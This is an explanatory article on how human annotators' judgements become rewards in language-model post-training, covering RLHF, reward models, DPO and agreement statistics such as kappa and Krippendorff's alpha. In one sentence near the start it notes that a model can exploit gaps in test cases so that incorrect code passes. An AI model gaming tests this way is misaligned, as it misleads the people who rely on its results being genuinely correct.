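# Human annotation as a reward source where no test can settle the answer

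## How human judgements become a reward when no test can check the answer

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Developers then shape how it answers people, in a stage called post-training. Much of post-training relies on a reward, which is a number attached to an answer. The training process pushes the model to increase that number. For some answers, a computer program can calculate the reward. For many others, it starts with people, usually paid contractors, who read what the model wrote and label, score or compare it. These people are annotators, though companies also call them raters, labellers or crowd workers.

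The request determines how much of the judging falls to annotators. For example, one chatbot user might want a function that sorts a list of numbers, another a condolence message for a colleague's religious family, and a third advice on whether to take a drug for which clinical trials have had conflicting results.

For the sorting function, a program can run the code on an empty list, a list with repeated values and a list of ten thousand random numbers, and compare each output with the correct order. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, lists the advantages of such a program: it returns the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run and needs no second model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a model can still find incorrect code that passes by exploiting gaps in the test cases. Tests of the output also can't show whether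 a beginner could follow the code or the explanation that comes with it.

A program can check less of the condolence message. It can count the words and confirm that the dead man's name is spelled as the user typed it, but it cannot determine whether a mention of God will comfort the family or sound presumptuous from a sender who does not share their faith.

A program can check parts of an answer to the drug question, such as whether a stated dose matches an official reference and whether a cited trial exists. It takes judgement to decide how much weight to give a small favourable trial against a larger one that found no effect, and how strongly to word the doubt. A future trial may settle whether the drug works, but training requires a reward before then.

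*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) divides tasks into verifiable ones, where an answer can be measured against a definitive ground truth, and non-verifiable ones, where the criteria are subjective, as with aesthetics or creativity. Each of the three requests mixes the two. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) describes many important tasks as only partially verifiable, because a prompt carries several requirements, a response may meet only some of them, and there may be no single reference answer. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on post-training, gives the example of a user who asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A program can check the letters but can't settle whether the poem is any good.

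A verifiable reward is one that a program computes without anyone's judgement, such as a passed unit test or a match with a known answer. A question is contested when informed, careful people answer it differently and no outside check decides between them. Many cases fall between the two. For example, a condolence message full of jokes could pass every automatic check, but almost any annotator would reject it. That verdict requires human judgement but isn't contested, so the label works much like a test result. Whether the message should mention God is contested, so a label on that point records the answer of one person or group. Both kinds of label go through the same steps to become a reward.

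### One judgement, followed through training

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people judge favourably. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build the InstructGPT models from its earlier GPT-3, in enough detail to follow one judgement from start to finish.

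Before any answers were compared, about 40 contractors wrote model answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The training set at this stage held about 13,000 prompts. Developers could stop there, but Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that good written answers are expensive, and that qualities such as tone, politeness and safety are hard to pin down in a single correct response. People often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write the ideal one.

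Suppose the prompt is the drug question and the model has produced two answers. Answer A describes both trials, explains that they conflict and suggests what to ask a doctor. Answer B recommends the drug plainly and gives a dose. The annotator's written instructions may determine her choice before her own opinion does. Annotators labelling InstructGPT's training data had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to usually put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A much more helpful answer could still win if it was slightly less truthful or harmless, but not in high-stakes areas, which the instructions said included medical advice. The same conscientious annotator could therefore choose B under the first set of instructions and A under the second.

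If the annotator chooses answer A over answer B, her choice is stored as a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the two answers, and a mark showing which one she preferred. The pair doesn't include her reasons, and the mark doesn't mean that A is right. Lambert stresses that the "chosen" answer is only the better of those shown, and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong. The InstructGPT annotators ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs from a single ranking. Those pairs overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them all into one dataset, the model trained on them overfit in a single pass, so the researchers kept the pairs from each prompt together.

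Preference pairs only cover answers that people have compared, but training produces hundreds of thousands of new ones. Developers therefore train a reward model, which gives any response a score. Ouyang and colleagues replaced the last layer of their fine-tuned language model with one that outputs a single number. They then trained the model on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts to score preferred answers higher than rejected ones. To test how much the result depended on particular people, they split their annotators into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for annotators whose choices were used in training. The score is a fallible prediction of somebody's preference, although some of the error is unavoidable where annotators disagree with each other.

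The last step needs no new human labels. The language model answers a fresh set of prompts, about 31,000 in this case, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the language model towards answers with high scores. A penalty limits the shift. What training maximises for a response y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

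where r is the reward model's score, π(y | x) is the probability that the model now gives that response, π_ref(y | x) is the probability before this stage began, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become far more likely than it used to be has to earn the increase with a higher score. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain, the penalty keeps the model close to the sort of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it also stops the model from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

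The annotator made one choice about one drug. But if the reward model has learned from her and other annotators to give high scores to medical answers that spell out conflicting evidence, the update also changes how the chatbot answers questions about quite different medicines.

### From choices to scores

A choice between two answers is not a number, so something has to convert one into the other. Nearly all RLHF uses a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score, and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people will prefer one answer to the other:

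P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the exponential is 1 and the probability is one half. As A's lead grows, the probability approaches 1. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this with the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates how likely one is to beat the other.

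Training uses the formula in reverse, working from observed choices to scores. Suppose that four annotators compare the two drug answers and three prefer A. To match that split, the model must give A a probability of 0.75, or odds of three to one, which requires a score gap equal to the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. Training finds this gap by minimising the average of −log P over the annotators' choices. That average is 0.69 with a gap of zero and 0.56 with a gap of 1.10. At 2.20, the gap that would match nine annotators in ten preferring A, it rises to 0.65, because the dissenter's choice now has a probability of only 0.10 and therefore a large −log P. If all four annotators had preferred A, training on their votes alone would increase the gap without limit. But a real reward model computes every score from the text with the same network, rather than storing a separate number for each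 answer, so the effect of one vote is balanced against the effects of votes on thousands of other pairs.

Under this formula, the data determine only the differences between scores, as Liu and colleagues note. Scores of 1.10 and 0 fit the four votes as well as 101.10 and 100. The reward therefore has no natural zero, and the pairs can't show whether both drug answers were good or both were dangerous. Ouyang and colleagues had to set a zero themselves, so they made the answers their annotators wrote score 0 on average.

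The gaps between scores also add up. If A beats B by three to one and B beats C by three to one, the model implies that A beats C by nine to one, even if nobody has compared them. People's preferences may not follow this rule. *Lecture 8*, from a course that accompanies Lambert's textbook, warns that preferences can be circular when the choices are complex, and that a single score has to represent helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness together.

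People also sometimes click the wrong answer, even when the right one is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, so the predicted probability can never exceed 95%. Under this assumption, the same three votes in four imply a gap of about 1.25 instead of 1.10, so the size of the reward depends partly on what developers assume about annotators. With or without the assumption, the fitted gap is the same whether each annotator picks the other answer a quarter of the time or a quarter of the annotators always pick it. That difference matters a lot when someone has to decide whose answer counts.

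The reward model is optional. The penalised objective above has an exact solution, in which the model gives each response its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this solution to show that the reward of a response equals β · log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so that term cancels. The resulting method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model directly on preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as existing methods, including PPO, at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding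 a dialogue. It still relies on the same human choices, with the same ambiguities.

The exact solution also shows how training can nearly eliminate a minority view from a model's answers. Suppose one annotator in four prefers B to A, and the model was equally likely to give either before this stage. With β at 1, a reward gap of ln 3 would leave the model giving A three times as often as B, which matches the vote. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. At that value, the best possible model would favour A by a factor of 3 to the power 50, or roughly 7 followed by 23 zeros. Real training stops well short of that optimum, but it moves in that direction.

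### What each form of judgement leaves out

The pairwise choice is only one way to record what an annotator thinks. Every alternative keeps something that the others discard.

| Form of judgement | What the annotator records | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Which of two answers is better | The reasons, the size of the difference, and whether either answer was acceptable |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | A score for one answer | A shared yardstick, since one annotator's 4 may be another's 3 |
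| Safe/unsafe label | Yes or no | How serious the harm is, and the setting in which it would occur |
| Graded rubric | A mark against each written criterion | Whatever the criteria leave out |
| Written critique | Comments in free text | A number that training can use without further conversion |

According to Lambert, developers mostly train on comparisons and keep ratings as supplementary information. One reason is that comparisons can be easier to give. Christiano and colleagues found that this was true in some domains, and that comparisons were just as useful as absolute scores for learning what people wanted. Comparisons also reduce the effect of annotators scoring by different standards, because a harsh annotator and a lenient one can give two condolence messages quite different marks but still rank them in the same order.

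Much of the information in a judgement is lost after the annotator has finished. Some interfaces ask how strongly she prefers an answer, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, or on an eight-point scale that rules ties out, as in Anthropic's early work. Lambert reports that developers then commonly reduce this rating to a binary signal before they train the reward model, so a slight preference counts the same as a strong one. The InstructGPT interface encouraged annotators to mark two answers as tied when their quality was similar, but Ouyang and colleagues then dropped the ties from the training data. If an annotator judged that a message with a prayer and a message without one would serve the grieving family equally well, that judgement had no effect on the reward. Ties can be kept, as Christiano and colleagues had done in 2017. They counted a tie as half a vote for each answer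 and threw out only the pairs that people said they could not compare.

Developers can also turn ratings into comparison pairs. Lambert describes a common method in which they pair the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. The result looks the same as a pair from a direct comparison, although nobody compared the two answers directly.

The yes-or-no label seems the simplest of these forms, but Ouyang and colleagues had trouble with it. Early in the project they asked whether an output was "potentially harmful", then dropped the question because annotators had to speculate too much about how the text would eventually be used. A toxic sentence does damage in a public chatbot but may be useful to a researcher building a toxicity filter. They replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the output contained violent content, gave harmful advice or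 denigrated a protected class. Annotators can answer these more consistently, but the questions miss any harm that is not on the list. The graded rubric goes further and divides the judgement into many small items. Dash and colleagues found that averaging over these items can reduce noise, but that partial credit can reward an incomplete answer.

A written critique preserves the most detail from an annotator's judgement. An annotator could explain that answer A handles the trials well but buries the one warning that an elderly patient needs. Lambert considers such feedback a richer signal that requires a more complicated set-up to collect and use. Ordinary chatbot users give the least detail, rating a single answer thumbs up or down with no other answer to compare it with.

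### Where the method came from, and where human labels enter now

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used RLHF to train simulated robots and players of Atari video games. They wanted a method for tasks where people could recognise good performance but nobody could write down a good reward. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. The software needed feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with the game or simulator, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Researchers later applied RLHF to text, starting with narrow tasks such as summarising.

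InstructGPT, in 2022, applied a reward learned from human judgements to whatever prompts customers submitted. Annotators preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many. Ouyang and colleagues said they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values.

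Since then, developers have moved as much training as they can to verifiable rewards. *What Broke & Why* recommends making tasks verifiable wherever possible and keeping learned rewards for open-ended helpfulness, which is mostly hard to check. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) notes that verifiable rewards depend on good reference answers that are also easy to check, which largely restricts their use to mathematics and code.

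The laboratories' own documents confirm that people still supply part of the training signal, but give little detail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, has the clearest statement. It says the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", the last of which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Anthropic repeated the statement in June for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Judging by its name, preference selection is the comparison step described above. The April card also says that post-training as a whole aims for behaviour that fits the values in Claude's constitution, a document in which Anthropic sets out how it wants the model to act. Annotators' choices are therefore one influence on the finished model, alongside the constitution.

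OpenAI describes its human data less precisely. Its *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (December 2025) says that OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 partly on information that users, human trainers and researchers "provide or generate". Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers a model released in September 2026, reports that the company and its vendors create data for a wide variety of tasks, and that experienced professionals helped produce examples of real knowledge work. The summary also lists ChatGPT conversations, subject to users' privacy settings, and synthetic data from earlier OpenAI models. It does not separate data that served as a reward from data that the model learned to imitate.

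Other models now do some of the supervising. According to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026), OpenAI described Astra as its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising the training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company's reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning and can follow specific guidelines and policies OpenAI has set. People wrote those policies, so human judgement still plays a part, though less directly than when people judge individual answers. How much of the reward still comes from direct comparisons is not public. Lambert describes the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models as unknown, and adds that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

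## Measuring how far annotators agree

A preference pair records what one annotator chose. To find out whether another would have chosen the same, developers ask several people to judge some of the same items and calculate how often their labels match. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items labelled by both annotators that received the same label from each. Two people can match often by chance, especially if they use one label most of the time, so chance-corrected statistics subtract the matches expected by chance. Statisticians have defined chance agreement in different ways, so the same labels can score 0.44 on one statistic and 0.88 on another.

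### Two annotators and a rare label

Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, label the same 100 chatbot replies as safe or unsafe. Both say safe on 85 replies, and both say unsafe on 5. Only Ana says safe on another 5, and only Ben says safe on the last 5. They match on 90 replies, so percent agreement is 90%.

Each of them called 90 replies safe and 10 unsafe. If they had handed out labels in those proportions without reading anything, they would both have said safe 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both unsafe 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Luck alone would therefore produce 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the remaining gap the annotators closed:

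κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Now suppose that half the replies are to prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. Ana and Ben both say safe on 45 replies and both say unsafe on 45. They disagree on the other 10, with each saying safe on 5. Agreement is still 90%, but each annotator now uses each label on half the replies, so chance agreement is only 50% and kappa rises to 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80.

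Most of the matches in the first batch were on replies that almost anyone would pass. When Ana flagged a reply as unsafe in that batch, Ben agreed only 5 times in 10, compared with 45 times in 50 in the second batch. Kappa closely tracks these rates. In the first batch it is 0.44, because Ben's rate of saying unsafe rises from 10% overall to 50% on the replies Ana flagged, which is 40 percentage points out of a possible 90.

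Critics of kappa reply that Ana and Ben may have been equally careful both times. Two annotators who each mislabel about 5% of replies at random, whether the reply is safe or unsafe, would produce both of these results. The low kappa in the first batch is therefore a poor measure of how careful the annotators were, but a better measure of how reliable their labels are. That batch has so few unsafe replies that a 5% error rate makes about half of Ana's flags false alarms. Kappas from different batches can't be compared unless the mix of replies is similar.

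Rare labels also make the estimate less precise. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval for kappa of about 0.16 to 0.73 in the first batch and 0.68 to 0.92 in the second. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these statistics, recommends reporting such intervals with every agreement figure.

Krippendorff's alpha, which comes from content analysis (the systematic coding of texts by trained readers), starts from disagreement instead:

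α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement, here 10%. De is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all annotators' pooled labels differ. Ana and Ben produced 200 labels in the first batch, 180 safe and 20 unsafe, so De is 2 × 180 × 20 / (200 × 199) = 0.181. Alpha is 1 − 0.10 / 0.181 = 0.45. When two annotators label everything, alpha differs slightly from Cohen's kappa, although James describes them as equivalent. Alpha includes a small-sample correction and uses the pooled share of each label, while kappa uses each annotator's own share.

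Kilem Gwet proposed a statistic called AC1 in 2001 to avoid low scores where raw agreement is high. It has the same form as kappa, with a different estimate of luck:

Pe = Σ πj(1 − πj) / (K − 1)

Here K is the number of possible labels and πj is the pooled share of label j. Gwet reasoned that annotators guess only on some items, and that a lopsided split between labels suggests little guessing. With 90% safe and 10% unsafe, Pe is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, compared with 0.82 for kappa. AC1 is therefore (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.88.

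The choice matters most when an annotator has stopped paying attention. The table shows two more cases with 90% agreement. The counts are, in order, the replies that both called safe, both called unsafe, only Ana called safe and only Ben called safe.

| Case | Counts | Agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies are rare | 85, 5, 5, 5 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Half the replies are unsafe | 45, 45, 5, 5 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
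| Ana is more lenient than Ben | 85, 5, 10, 0 | 90% | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Ana clicks "safe" every time | 90, 0, 10, 0 | 90% | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.89 |

The last row is the best argument against relying on AC1 alone, because AC1 goes up even though Ana's labels contain no information. The third row shows a problem with kappa that Krippendorff's supporters point out. All ten disagreements now run in the same direction, a sign that Ana and Ben apply different standards, yet kappa is slightly higher than when the disagreements were balanced. No single number distinguishes these cases, but the four counts do, and a paper can report them in one line.

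The same pattern appears in real data. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) had 46 paid contractors grade documents returned by search systems, answering four questions about each. The hardest question was whether the document fully resolved the searcher's need, and annotators answered yes only 11.8% of the time. On those answers Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators, was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846. By their formulas, both figures imply raw agreement of about 88%, when chance would give 79%. Each contractor's grades also determined which of two ranked lists that contractor preferred. Pairs of annotators agreed on the preferred list only 72.1% of the time, but kappa was 0.421, almost the same as for the yes-or-no question, because neither list was strongly favoured and agreement by chance was therefore much less likely.

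### More annotators, missing labels and ordered scales

Preference datasets often have three or more annotators per item. Fleiss' kappa handles this by counting pairs of annotators. If two annotators call a reply safe and a third calls it unsafe, one of the three possible pairs matches, so agreement on that reply is one third. In general, if n annotators label a reply and nj of them choose label j, agreement on that reply is

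Pi = Σ nj(nj − 1) / (n(n − 1))

The average of Pi over all replies replaces Po in kappa's formula, and Pe is the sum of each label's squared share. James notes that the formula needs the same number of labels on every item, though different people may supply them.

In most annotation projects, some people leave, skip items or join late. Alpha can still be calculated from the labels they produced. If a third annotator labels only 40 of Ana and Ben's 100 replies, the calculation includes those 40 labels and uses just Ana's and Ben's labels for the other 60 replies. A reply is excluded only if it has a single label, because there is no other label to compare it with.

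Ordered scales raise another problem, because a 4 and a 5 for the same answer are nearly the same judgement, while a 1 and a 5 are opposites. Ordinary kappa counts both as plain mismatches. Weighted kappa assigns each mismatch a cost:

κw = 1 − Σ wij·Oij / Σ wij·Eij

Oij is the share of items to which Ana gave i and Ben gave j, and Eij is the share expected by chance. The weight wij is the distance between the two ratings under linear weighting and the square of that distance under quadratic weighting. With quadratic weights, ratings of 4 and 5 get a weight of 1, and ratings of 1 and 5 get a weight of 16. The usual criticism of the statistic is that its value depends on this choice of weights. Alpha can also measure disagreement by squared distance, so it works on ordered scales with any number of annotators.

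For numerical ratings, psychologists and medical researchers mostly use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It splits the variation in ratings into real differences between the items, differences in how harsh the annotators are, and everything left over.

ICC = V(items) / (V(items) + V(annotators) + V(residual))

If these variances are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the ICC is 0.50. Another version measures consistency, which leaves out the annotators' harshness and gives 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71. The choice between them depends on how developers will use the ratings. Consistency is enough if they turn each annotator's ratings into preference pairs, because harshness cancels out, but not if they discard every answer rated below 3, because harshness then affects which answers remain. As with the rare-label problem, an ICC also falls when the items are all of similar quality, even if annotators' ratings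 stay just as close together.

| Statistic | Suits | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Any two annotators, as a first look | Includes matches due to luck |
| Cohen's kappa | Two annotators, unordered labels, nothing missing | Falls when one label is rare; can rise when annotators use labels at different rates |
| Weighted kappa | Two annotators, ordered scale | Depends on the chosen weights |
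| Fleiss' kappa | Several annotators, the same number of labels on each item | Falls when one label is rare |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of annotators, missing labels, any type of scale | Depends on the chosen distance; also falls when one label is rare |
| Gwet's AC1 | Very uneven, unordered labels | Can stay high when an annotator ignores the items |
| ICC | Numerical ratings | Has several versions that give different answers; depends on how varied the items are |

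The ICC and alpha can give quite different values for the same ratings. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented mental-health messages on eight five-point scales. The psychiatrists agreed least on how well a response made clear the limits of what an AI can do, with an ICC of 0.087 for a single psychiatrist and an alpha of −0.203. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low.

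A negative alpha can come from different standards as well as from opposite preferences, because a steady gap between two annotators counts in full as disagreement. If one annotator gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2, alpha would be close to −1, although neither had ranked any response above another. Something similar seems to have happened with one psychiatrist, who gave a 2 to 92% of all the responses and to 96% of those that a colleague had rated 4. The psychiatrist's ratings hardly depended on the colleague's.

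### What a panel's average adds

All the figures so far describe how well one annotator's label predicts another's. Developers who collect several labels per item usually train on the average or the majority, which is steadier. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k annotators, Rk, from the reliability of one, R1:

Rk = k·R1 / (1 + (k − 1)·R1)

The formula follows from treating each rating as the item's value plus the annotator's error. Averaging k ratings leaves the item's value unchanged and divides the variance of the errors by k, as long as the errors are independent.

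Schmidt and colleagues measured both quantities. On a scale from 0 to 4, two annotators graded a document within one step of each other in 77.8% of cases. Alpha for a single annotator was 0.571 (95% confidence interval 0.535 to 0.604), and leaving out any one of the 46 annotators kept it between 0.554 and 0.581. The reliability of the panel's mean grade was 0.802. Solving the formula for k with 0.571 and 0.802 gives 3.04 annotators. Each document had at least three annotators, and the 2,268 documents received 7,080 grades, an average of 3.12 each.

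The psychiatrists' ratings also match the formula's prediction. With all eight scales pooled, the ICC was 0.269 for one psychiatrist and 0.525 for the average of three. But these matches confirm only the arithmetic, because researchers calculate both ICCs from the same variances. To test whether errors are independent, someone would have to recruit a second panel and compare the two panels' averages.

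Each extra annotator raises the reliability of the average rating by less than the one before. If one annotator's reliability is 0.571, averaging three annotators raises it to 0.80, five to 0.87 and ten to 0.93. On the scale where psychiatrists agreed least, reaching 0.80 would take 42 of them. That average would also blend the strict standard with the lenient one, and Jafari and colleagues object that such an average matches no psychiatrist's actual judgement.

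### How much agreement preference data show

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) measured how far annotators agreed on preference pairs and recorded how they read them. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs from a dataset of conversations that Anthropic published in 2022. The researchers recruited 300 native English speakers through Prolific, an online platform, and paid each $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs. The software blurred all the text until the annotator moved the mouse over it, so it could record which words people read, in what order and for how long.

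Alpha was 0.25. The original dataset had only one label per pair, and the new annotators matched that label 59% of the time. For comparison, de Langis and colleagues cite the 63% agreement with annotators that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported when they published the data.

The mouse records give some indication of which labels to trust, which an agreement statistic alone can't do. Annotators went back to something they had already read in 54% of trials, most often the answer they went on to choose, and those who did so were more likely to agree with each other. Annotators who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the two answers, and they read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315 for those who agreed. The share of words they read was unrelated to agreement. These are correlations, and a hard pair of answers could cause both the hesitation and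 the disagreement.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time in a 2020 project on summaries, and that the InstructGPT annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. OpenAI chose the InstructGPT annotators partly because they agreed with its researchers, so the 72.6% figure is probably higher than an unselected group would reach. *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data automatically, found nearly 80% agreement between people on 300 samples. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) covers two large public datasets, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs with three to five each).

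| Preference data | Who is compared | Reported figure | Chance-corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 2020 (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*) | Annotators and researchers | 77% | about 0.54 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*) | Annotators with each other | 72.6% | about 0.45 |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 (cited by de Langis and colleagues) | Bai and colleagues with their annotators | 63% | about 0.26 |
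| MultiPref (*Diverging Preferences*) | Annotators with each other | Weighted kappa 0.268 | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 (*Diverging Preferences*) | Annotators with each other | Weighted kappa 0.389 | 0.389 |
| 300 sampled pairs, 2025 (*TaP*) | Annotators with each other | nearly 80% | about 0.60 |
| Reading-process study, 2025 (de Langis and colleagues) | Annotators with each other | Alpha 0.25 | 0.25 |

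The values marked "about" are conversions. If annotators must choose one of two answers and each position is chosen about half the time, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and kappa is 2p − 1, where p is the proportion of agreement. Under these conditions, the 63% from 2022 converts to a kappa of about 0.26, nearly the same as the alpha of 0.25 from 2025, though 63% looks like a better result.

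The two weighted kappas are harder to compare. MultiPref's annotators compared the answers directly, while HelpSteer2's annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5. Researchers then took the difference between the ratings, counting a gap of one point as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. This procedure may partly explain HelpSteer2's higher kappa.

An alpha of 0.25 means a panel would need 12 annotators per pair to reach a reliability of 0.80, according to the Spearman-Brown formula. One label per pair can still train a useful reward model, because independent errors partly cancel across similar pairs.

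Agreement between annotators also gives a rough idea of how accurate a reward model could be. The InstructGPT reward models matched the annotators they were trained on 72.4% of the time, about as often as those annotators matched each other (72.6%). Human agreement isn't necessarily the limit, and James cites a warning against treating it as a hard ceiling. A perfect model would always predict the more popular answer. If every pair were equally divisive, 72.6% agreement would mean that about 84% of annotators chose the popular answer for each pair, so a perfect model would be right about 84% of the time. If annotators were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the others, it would be right only 72.6% of the time. The true ceiling lies between these figures, but the agreement rate alone isn't enough to narrow the range.

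*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, lists three RLHF projects that reported agreement rates from 63% to 77%, which supports the point that annotators often disagree. Jafari and colleagues cite it for the claim that a review of major RLHF papers found agreement statistics missing from most methodology sections, but its passage on disagreement between evaluators does not count the papers that left them out.

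Better evidence on reporting comes from the wider field of natural language processing. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. They concluded that papers substantially underreport agreement values and annotators' pay, training and backgrounds. Researchers described how they recruited annotators for about 90% of tasks, but mentioned training for only 18.7%. Papers that used people to evaluate a model's output gave less detail than papers that used them to build a dataset. Few of these tasks are likely to involve RLHF, so the audit makes the claim about RLHF papers plausible but doesn't establish it.

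Such audits depend on annotation too, because even deciding what a paper reports leaves room for judgement. When Kunilovskaya and colleagues checked their categories by hand, annotators agreed 79.2% of the time, with an average alpha of 0.585. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), an audit of human evaluation in 284 papers, coders reached 73% agreement after several rounds of feedback.

### Where the thresholds come from

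Researchers usually judge an agreement figure against published cut-offs. The most common labels for kappa come from a 1977 paper by the statisticians Landis and Koch, who called values from 0.21 to 0.40 fair, from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. Krippendorff set a stricter standard for content analysis, under which researchers rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard the rest. For the ICC, Jafari and colleagues follow the psychologist Domenic Cicchetti's 1994 guidelines for clinical tests, in which values below 0.40 are poor and values of 0.75 or higher are excellent.

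As a result, researchers describe similar numbers very differently. De Langis and colleagues call their alpha of 0.25 fair and note that it is within the usual range for subjective tasks, though by Krippendorff's rule they should discard the data. Kunilovskaya and colleagues say their 0.585 is commonly regarded as decent. Schmidt and colleagues point out that their 0.571 falls below the level Krippendorff treats as reliable, and they base their analysis on panel averages instead.

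Krippendorff's standard suits the work it was designed for. A researcher who pays readers to count how often newspapers mention a strike wants the readers to be interchangeable, and a low alpha means that the instructions are unclear or that somebody isn't following them. The minimum acceptable alpha should also depend on how much harm a wrong conclusion would do. On a contested question, though, annotators are not interchangeable, and a developer may have hired them because their views differ.

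Suppose annotators compare pairs of condolence messages, where one version mentions God and the other doesn't. They split 70 to 30 on every pair, favouring the religious version in half the pairs and the secular version in the other half. All of them have settled views and never click the wrong button. Two annotators chosen at random will agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.16. This is bad data by any of the published cut-offs, although every label accurately records the annotator's view. A developer could raise kappa by dismissing annotators who often side with the minority, or by instructing annotators to always prefer one version, but either step would remove the disagreement that the labels were supposed to record.

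The split itself can still be measured well. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a panel of 21 annotators would estimate the share who prefer each version with a reliability of 0.80, even though any two of them often disagree. James describes two related proposals. One is to repeat the whole annotation exercise with a new group and see whether the results are similar, instead of applying fixed cut-offs. The other is to report the reliability of the aggregated label instead of that of a single annotator. Both are more useful than a universal threshold for contested questions, but neither shows whether each annotator would give the same answer a month later. Testing that requires asking the same annotators again.

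### When annotators share a mistake

High agreement shows that annotations are reliable, meaning that annotators apply a standard in the same way, but it doesn't show that they are valid, because the standard may be wrong. If the instructions told annotators to prefer the longer answer, every statistic in this section would be close to 1, and a model trained on the resulting reward would learn to ramble. James warns that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, as can tight deadlines, which push annotators towards the same superficial cues.

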